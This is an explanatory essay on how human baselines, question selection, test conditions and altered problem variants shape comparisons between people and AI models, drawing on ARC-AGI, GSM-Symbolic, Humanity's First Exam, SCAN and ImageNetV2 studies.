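If ten people each try the same ten puzzles and give 60 correct answers out of 100, the average person scores 60%. But if each puzzle was solved by at least two people, the tester can also truthfully report that people solved 100% of them, even if each person scored exactly 60%. In that case, a program that solved eight of the puzzles would beat everyone on the panel and still be 20 points short of the "human" score.

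Two successes are also weak evidence that most people can solve a puzzle. A random panel of ten will include at least two solvers 62% of the time if only one person in five can solve it, and 26% of the time if only one in ten can.

### The three ARC panels

The first two people tested on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task, according to Chollet and colleagues. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested far more people on the 800 public tasks, with about ten people trying each task. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

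On the public evaluation tasks, these workers averaged 60.2% within the two attempts that the official rules allow. For 97.8% of the tasks, at least one worker found the solution within two attempts. The same answers therefore give a human score of 60% or 98%, depending on whether it measures the average worker or the share of tasks that anyone solved. The preview of o3 scored 76% in December 2024, above the average online worker and well below the two original testers, but each of these scores comes from a different set of tasks.

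The table compares this study with the panels for the two later tests.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (H-ARC) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,729 | 407 | 486 |
| Place | online | conference room | test centre in San Francisco |
| Pay | $10, with a possible $1 bonus | $115–150, plus $5 per task solved | $115–140, plus $5 per game finished |
| Time | no limit per task; 23 to 29 minutes in total on average | 90-minute sessions | 90-minute sessions, at most 30 minutes per game |
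| Average success | 76.2% on training tasks and 64.2% on evaluation tasks, in three attempts | 62% of attempts at all candidate test inputs | 42% of plays of the public games reached the end |
| Solved by someone | 790 of 800 tasks | every task kept, by at least two people | every game kept, by at least two people |

The H-ARC average reflects effort as well as ability. Of the 946 people who received evaluation tasks, 242 left before finishing all five. The two-attempt average would drop to 52.4% if they had failed every task they skipped, and would rise to 65.4% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic. About a third of participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

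For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues kept a candidate task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts. They later had two testers complete every evaluation task. After this selection, people succeeded on 66% of the test inputs they attempted. Tasks that most people found easy went into the public training set, so the average on the hidden tasks may well be lower. The leading models' scores of about 90% are therefore probably well above this panel's average, though below the advertised human score of 100%.

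Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between success and a person's occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or self-reported talent for puzzles, which weakens the suspicion that such a panel attracts people who are unusually good at puzzles. The pay may have lowered the average, since people who have 90 minutes and get $5 per solution can earn more by skipping hard tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation saw a few people do this in the ARC-AGI-3 sessions and excluded their sessions from its analysis.

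The ARC-AGI-3 players came from the general public, and each had one attempt at a game they had never seen. ARC Prize excluded records of people playing early versions online from the baseline because some of them might have practised before logging in. Players finished every level in 145 of the 342 plays that ARC Prize published for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of twelve finished sp80. The hidden games are harder, so the average player probably finishes fewer of them.

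### Who counts as 100% in ARC-AGI-3

At first, ARC-AGI-3 set its 100% mark at the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid relying on an exceptional performance.

Critics on the forum Hacker News objected that the second-best of ten is not an ordinary person. One post roughly estimated the score of a middling player who completes 60% of the levels and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the reference player. Since the rule squares the ratio of actions, this player would get

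$$0.6\times\left(\frac{1}{1.5}\right)^2\approx 27\%.$$

The estimate ignores the extra weight given to later levels, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. An AI that played just like a typical person would have scored well below 100%.

Chollet replied in the same discussion on behalf of the ARC Prize Foundation. He said that many of the players were unemployed or underemployed, whereas other AI tests often use experts with doctorates as their baseline. He considered the second-best result very achievable because even the best player took far more actions than necessary. The scoring was meant to discount brute-force search and reward success on the harder levels. This is a good answer to the charge that the standard was out of reach, but it doesn't show that the standard represents typical human performance.

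In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed the level, partly to reflect more typical play. But the median still leaves out everyone who failed. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if only two people complete a level, the slower of them sets the baseline. Only two of the twelve people who tried sp80 completed its last level, and the slower of them is also the second-best player, so the change makes no difference there. The same is true of the last level in four other public games, which only two or three people completed.

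Another commenter asked what an AI would score if it copied the moves of a randomly chosen human player. The published results give an upper limit for the five public games that exactly ten people played. If nobody had lost marks for extra actions, the players would have averaged 67% across the five games and 44% on ka59, where three of them did not complete a single level. The 67% limit is consistent with momom2's rough estimate that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

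GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is therefore much higher than an average person's score, and its 62.7% in the Standard harness may be no worse than average. The scores below 1% in March were far below the average person's under any of these definitions.

### How choosing questions creates a gap

People can also outscore models because of how testers choose the questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, for instance, uses questions that at least one model had got wrong.

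Imagine 1,000 candidate questions on which people and a model are equally good overall. On half of them, a person has an 80% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 40% chance. On the other half, the chances are reversed, so both average 60%. A tester now gives every question once to a person and once to the model, and keeps those that the person solved and the model failed. If their answers are independent within each half, the tester keeps

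$$500\times0.8\times0.6=240$$

questions from the half that suits people, and

$$500\times0.4\times0.2=40$$

from the half that suits the model.

If the tester reports the original answers to these 280 questions, people score 100% and the model scores zero. Asking the same questions again gives fairer figures, but a large gap remains.

| Questions kept | People, new attempts | Model, new attempts |
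|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| The 600 that a person solved | 67% | 53% |
| The 280 that a person solved and the model failed | 74% | 46% |

The model's score would rise from zero to 46% on the second attempt even though the model had not improved, and a reader could easily mistake this for progress. If the tester had instead kept the questions that the model solved and the person failed, the model would have led by the same 28 or 29 points.

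The middle row is closest to ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, whose designers discarded tasks that too few people could solve. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also selected for human success, since its reviewers had to agree unanimously on the answers. The calculation can't show how much of the real gaps comes from selection, because that depends on how much the questions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. If the same questions were hard for both, selection would not contribute to the gaps.

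Selection matters for claims about average ability. The 40-point gap between people and GPT-6 Astra on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, for example, applies to the selected questions and not to photographs and videos in general. But a model that repeatedly miscounts the mugs in a picture has a real weakness, however the testers chose that picture. In the invented example, 240 of the 280 questions really are harder for the model than for people, so the method is good for finding weaknesses but poor for measuring how common they are.

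### Performance and competence

A low score can also come from the conditions of a test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. *Competence* is what a person, animal or machine knows, and *performance* is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. But babies stared for longer, as if surprised, when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float. They apparently knew that unsupported objects fall, and dropped their toys because they had poor control of their hands.

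Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learnt some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His difficulty with language was therefore not just that he couldn't speak.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. One is to give the machine human limits, for example by passing its pictures through a model of the human eye. Another is to give people the machine's limits. Many image-recognition networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and will label a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle with high confidence. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance. The third is to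 use different versions of a task when identical ones would be unfair, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

GPT-5.6 Sol's early results on ARC-AGI-3 are a good example of a performance limit. In the official harness, no leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels with its developer's memory features switched on. The model could evidently work out the game, but the official harness had kept it from using what it learned.

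The format in which players receive the screen may also affect their scores. ARC Prize says that people and models got identical information, but a critic on Hacker News objected that people could use their eyes and models could not. An experiment along Firestone's lines would give people the 4,096 cells as a list of numbers. Their scores would probably fall, even though they would understand games as well as before.

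Claude Fable 5 did much better on ActiveVision as a coding agent, so the test conditions caused part of its original failure. But it still fell far short of people, who had no coding tools, so a lack of tools is a poor explanation for the rest of the gap.

Defenders of a system could use the distinction between performance and competence to excuse any failure, because they can always suggest another obstacle. To prevent this, Firestone would hold these comparisons to the standard of infant research, where psychologists have to test a suspected obstacle or argue that it makes no relevant difference. The distinction also applies to success. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises the common assumption that accuracy is a good guide to competence. It compares people with three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles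 organised by concept, and varies the puzzles' format, the amount of reasoning and the use of programming tools.

### What testers should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers most of what readers need to judge a human score. Testers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. If the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score, testers should justify the choice. Testers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

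The ARC-AGI-3 study meets much of this standard, since ARC Prize published the pay, the time limits and step-by-step records of the public games. The human score of "100%" on ARC-AGI-2 would need a justification, because it is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, while a model's score is the share that one model solves.

Burnell and colleagues set a higher standard for choosing participants, which is a representative sample of adults. None of the three ARC panels meets this standard, and neither do the sixteen graduates who took BabyVision, although the graduates' average is still a useful baseline for adults with degrees. The three people who took ActiveVision were enough to show that people can answer its questions, but too few to show how much scores vary among people in general.

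Burnell and colleagues also want the same conditions for people and models, whereas Firestone sometimes prefers different ones. Identical conditions are easier to check, but they can favour one side. For example, a harness that discards a model's reasoning favours people. ARC Prize publishes separate scores for the two harnesses, which is a reasonable compromise because readers can see how much the conditions affect the result.

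## Familiar problems with changed details

A tester can take a problem that models already solve and write *variants* of it, which change the wording, numbers or layout but keep the same underlying problem. A model that has learnt a general method should do about as well on the variants as on the original, while one that remembers the original answer or relies on a shortcut should do worse. These tests supplied some of the best-known evidence that language models do not really reason. Most of that evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since found other explanations for part of it.

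### Adding in base nine

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on *counterfactual* tasks, which keep the usual procedure but change one of its assumptions. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base nine, which has no digit 9 and writes nine as "10". The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. The 7 and the 2 make nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and then the 2, the 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. Anyone who understands why we carry at ten can work out how to carry at nine.

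The models often did much better than chance on the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule, so misunderstanding is a less likely cause of the drop. The models must have learnt something general, since reciting alone would have produced very few correct sums in base nine. But part of their skill depended on the ordinary version, which is far more common in training data.

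People would make more mistakes in base nine too, at least at first, so a fair test needs a human comparison. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes one that Lewis and Mitchell made in 2024 with letter puzzles. In the ordinary alphabet, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *ijk* should change to *ijl*. If the alphabet instead begins *x, f, m, q, b*, and *xfm* changes to *xfq*, then *fmq* should change to *fmb*, because *b* comes after *q*. People generally coped with reordered alphabets, and even with one made of symbols, but several GPT models did worse on these than on the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also used puzzles made of grids of digits with one blank cell. Moving the blank away from the bottom right corner hardly affected people, but it lowered the models' scores. These models therefore depended on familiar forms more than people did, though all of them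 are now old.

### New names and numbers

The most widely cited test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and used a program to fill each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers, which gave 5,000 variants. The team, mostly at Apple, tested 25 models on them.

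They also wrote harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. The next version lowers the price again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, so an hour costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A third version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which leaves $18. The harder versions are new problems rather than variants, because they need more steps.

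The table gives the accuracy of five of the models. The last column belongs to a separate experiment with irrelevant clauses.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
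| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but cost Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, about eight points. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into that data. (The later section on leaked questions covers GSM1k, a newly written set of similar problems that tests this suspicion.)

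However, the original score rests on only 100 questions. A model with an 85% chance of solving each one will usually score between about 78% and 92%, depending on luck, and many of the reported drops are smaller than seven points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, but acknowledge that these would not be significant under a different test, which critics consider more suitable.

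Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounted for 50 variants of one question being much less informative than 50 unrelated questions. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The team then tried four new prompts, which either reworded the worked examples or asked for a short program instead of a written solution. Five of the eight models showed no significant change with any of the new prompts.

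They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, and that this accounted for half of the significant drops that remained. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection that larger numbers might explain the drops, and had shown that two of the models could do sums of this size almost perfectly. Both findings can be true, because a sum is harder within a word problem than on its own. Długosz and colleagues found that particular models had trouble doing two things at once, among other weaknesses.

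A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, since 100 questions are too few to detect a small one. 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants, which supports the original paper. But every model answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier, for instance because their numbers were smaller, most models would score lower on the variants without having memorised anything.

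Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between sets of variants. The best and worst of Gemma 2 9B's 50 sets differed by more than 12 points. The standard deviation was 3 points, while 100 unrelated questions with a 79% chance of success on each would give about 4. The variation therefore shows only that the model solved some versions of a problem and failed others, which a pupil with a reliable method would rarely do.

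### One irrelevant sentence

The largest drops came from adding clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the variants to 63.1% on the problems with these added clauses, and Phi-3 mini's fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

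The models may have learnt the shortcut of using every number in a problem, because school problems rarely include one that the solver does not need. Or they may have left out the five small kiwis to be helpful, since someone who mentions that those kiwis are small may not want them counted.

The second explanation is more plausible for some questions than for others. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but a reader might reasonably leave out the donated items and get $39. Another question gives today's prices for some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks for the total to pay now. The total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which no sensible reading of the question supports.

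In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested whether ambiguity explained the earlier drop in accuracy. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the experiment used 945 new ones, with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 answered them, and scores fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses truly irrelevant, and on those questions the models lost between zero and two points, which is within the range of chance.

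Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the drop, but this filtering may exaggerate how much. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause that said an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, although last month's price has no obvious bearing on today's bill. It kept one that said four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which is unlikely to mislead anyone. A language model that removes every clause it finds confusing may also remove the ones that other language models get wrong. However, Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drop on those was still indistinguishable from zero.

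Two other results suggest that at least some of the models were really distracted. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two small models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. These examples should have made the intended reading clear, but Llama 3 8B did no better with them and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

The second result comes from *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), which compared irrelevant clauses with filler text of the same length. Filler without digits had no measurable effect on accuracy, so the extra length was not the problem. When the models reasoned step by step, filler that used the same number as the irrelevant clause, but only as a descriptive detail, lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. The irrelevant clause lowered it by about twice as much. Roughly half of the drop therefore came from the presence of an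 extra number, even one the models had no reason to use.

Stronger models seem to handle changes to familiar problems better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 GSM8K problems. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained distracting context. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. Earlier studies had found much larger effects, including a performance drop of more than 30% when testers just reordered the sentences of a problem.

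Irrelevant numbers can mislead people too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble, France, told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. They presumably knew that the number of animals doesn't determine the captain's age, but they had learnt at school that a problem has an answer and that its numbers lead to it. A tester could give the same questions to a group of adults to find out whether the kiwi question is ambiguous or models are unusually easy to distract.

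### Larger versions of old puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which changed the size of puzzles instead of their details. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. There are three pegs. To move the largest disc, the player first has to move all the others out of the way, and afterwards has to move them back on top. If $M_n$ is the smallest number of moves for $n$ discs, then

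$$M_n = 2M_{n-1}+1 = 2^n-1.$$

The method is the same for any number of discs, so a solver that has understood the method should be able to solve larger versions of the puzzle. The reasoning models of early 2025 solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Close to that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The paper took this as a sign of a basic limit to the models' reasoning.

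Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He first objected that the models had to write out every move, and that some stopped because the list would be too long. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, several models wrote a correct one.

His other objection concerned a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. Apple included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure, so a model would have failed even if it had proved the puzzle impossible.

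The zero scores on the impossible puzzles are therefore meaningless. The objection about length is also serious, because a single wrong move made the whole answer wrong. A solver that got each move right 99.9% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others, would complete ten discs only 36% of the time and fifteen discs practically never. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a slip, and nobody would infer that they can't reason.

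But the program is weaker evidence than it seems, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi appear in many programming textbooks, and a model can reproduce one without being able to follow the method itself. Neither objection explains the results on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11, so the length of the solution can't explain the failure. Apple's researchers suggested that examples of the river puzzle at this size were rare in the training data. If so, the failure would show the same dependence on familiar cases that Wu and colleagues had found in base nine.

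### Right answers from unintended rules

Besides changing a question to discover a shortcut indirectly, a tester can ask for the rule. In 2025 Beger and colleagues tested people and models on ConceptARC, the grid puzzles organised by concepts such as "inside" or "above". Both had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words.

When given the grids as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied more often than people's on surface features that the puzzles' designers had not intended. Suppose a puzzle asks the solver to keep the topmost shape, and the text version represents each colour by a digit. If the topmost shape has the highest digit in every example and in the test, "keep the shape with the highest digit" gives the right grid. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, and it fails if the colours are swapped.

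With pictures, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, but a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea, which the models then failed to apply. Accuracy alone therefore understated the models' grasp of the concepts with pictures and overstated it in the other format.

A model may make up its stated rule after finding an answer, so the rule doesn't prove how the model found it. In the later experiment by Beger and colleagues on ARC-AGI-1, models' answers often contradicted programs that the same models had written. People's explanations of their own thinking can be wrong too. Recolouring the grids would be a good check, because it breaks the digit rule but leaves the intended one intact.

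### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, also uses variants, but to test whether a model that can answer an easy question does so every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions from scratch, so there is no famous original for a model to remember.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one *seed* question and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout. The questions cover 20 basic skills, such as counting, simple arithmetic, transforming strings of symbols according to a rule, and following instructions about the answer's format. One public question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

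*Pass@1* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in one attempt, and *pass^k* is the share that it answers correctly in all of *k* attempts. Kelly and colleagues count a model as passing a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly in all four attempts, so it fails if any of its 16 answers is wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 18 models. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that it answered 97.8% of questions correctly in single attempts and passed 92.4% of families. If its mistakes had been spread evenly and at random, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been

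$$0.978^{16}\approx 0.70.$$

It would then have passed only about 70% of families. It did much better than that, so its mistakes must cluster in certain families. An invented model shows how the two scores can fit together. Suppose that it never fails on 92% of the families, and that on the other 8% it gets each answer right with a probability of 72.5%. Its single-attempt score is

$$0.92\times1+0.08\times0.725=0.978.$$

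It almost never gets 16 in a row right in the weak families, because $0.725^{16}$ is about 0.006. It therefore passes 92% of families, nearly the same as Astra.

This is better for users than random mistakes would be, because people can learn to avoid a weakness confined to certain kinds of question. Most of the wrong answers across all the models were visual. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. But such a weakness is also easy to miss, because someone who tried the invented model once on a question from a weak family would have a nearly three-in-four chance of seeing a correct answer.

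The models differ much more on repeated attempts than on single ones. The five best scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but between 80.5% and 92.4% on whole families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families and the weakest model 18.6%, although even the weakest could solve at least 98.5% of them at least once. Most of its failures were therefore due to inconsistency rather than inability to solve the questions.

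Agents that carry out longer tasks have a similar problem. *New Paper*, a post about the reliability of such agents, describes an experiment in which agents attempted each task five times with reworded instructions. They often failed tasks they had already solved, and their consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%. Over 18 months, accuracy had improved substantially but reliability only modestly. These figures are not comparable with the exam's, because a long task gives an agent many more chances to make a mistake than an exam question does.

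The exam's human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, seven points below Astra. By that measure, the best models are already more accurate than people on questions that Kelly and colleagues selected for being easy for people. The team kept a seed question only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly. If the 90.8% refers to those questions, about 37% of them had one wrong answer among the four raters, which is a lot for questions chosen to be easy. The team selected the questions partly by using the mistakes of five older models from the spring of 2026, so the selection was not aimed at Astra.

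The raters' average is for single attempts, and Faisal gives no human figure for whole families, so Astra's 92.4% and the raters' 90.8% do not show that the two are about equal. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right and their mistakes were unrelated, they would get all four questions of a family right 68% of the time and 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because their mistakes cluster too, since some people are careless and some pictures are confusing.

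It is also unclear how the 16-answer standard would apply to a person, because someone who sees the same mugs a second time will remember the first answer and repeat it, right or wrong, whereas a model starts afresh on every attempt. A fairer comparison would give each person the four variants once, some days apart, and count the families answered without a mistake. Models tested the same way, with one attempt at each variant, would score higher than they do officially, since they would need only four correct answers instead of 16.

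## Training on one kind of data and testing on another

Outsiders can seldom check whether a commercial model's training data already included the changes made in a variant of a test. Researchers who train their own, usually smaller, systems can deliberately leave something out of the training data and then test the systems on it, knowing that they can't succeed by recalling it from training.

### A verb taught on its own

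Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a network has to translate into actions. One command is "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" means that the walking comes first. To walk around left, the network must turn left and walk, four times over. To jump opposite left, it must turn left twice and then jump. The correct answer is therefore

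```
LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP
```

When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands, their best network translated 99.8% of them correctly. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right.

Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. They tested the networks on commands that combined "jump" with modifiers that had appeared with the other verbs in training. Of 180 network designs, the best got 1.2% of these commands right. Lake and Baroni did not test people, but it is hard to imagine someone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" but not "jump twice".

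The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave much higher accuracy, about 90%. A command such as "walk left" already requires a left turn, so the networks had often seen that action combined with others, but they had seen the jumping action only on its own. Even so, one network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

A few more examples of "jump" did not solve the problem. With 8 commands combining "jump" with other words in the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. It could evidently learn to use the verb, but only from many more examples than a person seems to need.

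A reply to this work, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The comparison with people may also be unfair, because English speakers already know that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run", but nothing in the training data establishes this. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the network might lack the evidence for it. A fairer comparison would use words that are new to people too.

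### People and a network learn invented words

The debate behind these experiments was under way by 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They called this property *systematicity* and held that neural networks could not explain it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni set out to answer them by testing people and a network on the same invented language.

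Some of its words stood for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. Three others repeated or rearranged the colours around them. "Fep" made the colour before it appear three times. "Blicket" put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped the sequences on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green.

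Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new instructions. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. A common error was to treat every word as the name of a colour.

The network had an ordinary design and about 1.4 million parameters, but it was trained in an unusual way, through *meta-learning*, in which a system practises learning. It answered questions about a long series of small languages, each with its own rules and a handful of examples. Its parameters were then fixed, and it had to work out the test language from the examples alone. It was right 82.4% of the time and made some of the same kinds of mistake as people. This similarity is less surprising because Lake and Baroni had added human-style mistakes to the practice answers about as often as people made them.

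A version of the method also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" problem from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the network got every answer wrong on SCAN commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the 100,000 practice languages with 200 that Lake and Baroni had kept for testing the network. If one ignores which word stands for what, 179 of the 200 had a combination of rules that had already occurred in practice. For most of the 200, the network might therefore have needed only to match words to a familiar set of rules. It also did badly on some of them, and in the worst case it answered 41% of the questions correctly, partly because it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times".

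In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They gave it 100 new instructions in the test language and varied which words stood for which colours. It got 51 of the instructions right every time and 25 wrong every time. The choice of colour should make no difference, but on one kind of instruction the network scored 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

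The rules in its practice languages always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a word for "repeat five times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once", which only requires copying. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles. It could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although its training had included rules that produced three and five. This is their most telling result because the missing rules were the only change.

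Lake and Baroni had already conceded much of this. They said the method works on new instructions when the new language is like the practice languages, but does not extend to other kinds of language. They also reported that their best network had learnt some rules that were absent from its practice, so the limit is not absolute. The two sides disagree more about whether the network should be called human-like than about what it can do.

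Nobody has settled that, because the critics did not test people on the new instructions. People got about a fifth of the original ones wrong, and might well fail some of the 25 that the network failed. They would be much less likely to fail to learn a word for "four times" after learning words for "three times" and "five times".

### New photographs of the same things

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran a milder version of the same experiment on image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Many networks are trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, so outsiders know what the networks were trained on. The researchers made a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying workers on the same platform to check the labels.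 Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%.

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older ones, and the models' ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular photographs in the old test, since newer models had been through more of that tuning and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues restored nearly all the lost accuracy by choosing only the easiest of the new photographs, so a small, unintended difference in selection had been enough to cause the drop. The difference did not have the same effect on people, who score about equally on the two sets, according to an experiment cited by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

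For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked people to photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random. ImageNet mostly shows a chair upright and in a typical place, so a network can use the surroundings as a shortcut. Without such help, the performance of leading networks dropped by 40 to 45%. However, the random choices remove only the shortcuts they were designed to remove. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) notes that ObjectNet has biases of its own, since it contains only common indoor objects that people can move.

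### Separating robustness from general accuracy

A model that does better than its rivals on unusual photographs may simply be better at recognising photographs. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined *effective robustness* as the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

The function $\beta$ is a line fitted to the accuracies of many standard models on the old and new test sets. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on the new test set was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. Taori and colleagues used the same idea but fitted their line on a transformed scale. The table applies Recht and colleagues' simpler formula to two invented models.

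| Model | Ordinary photographs | Predicted on new ones | Actual on new ones | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68.6% | 68.1% | −0.5 points |
| B | 70% | 57.5% | 61.5% | +4.0 points |

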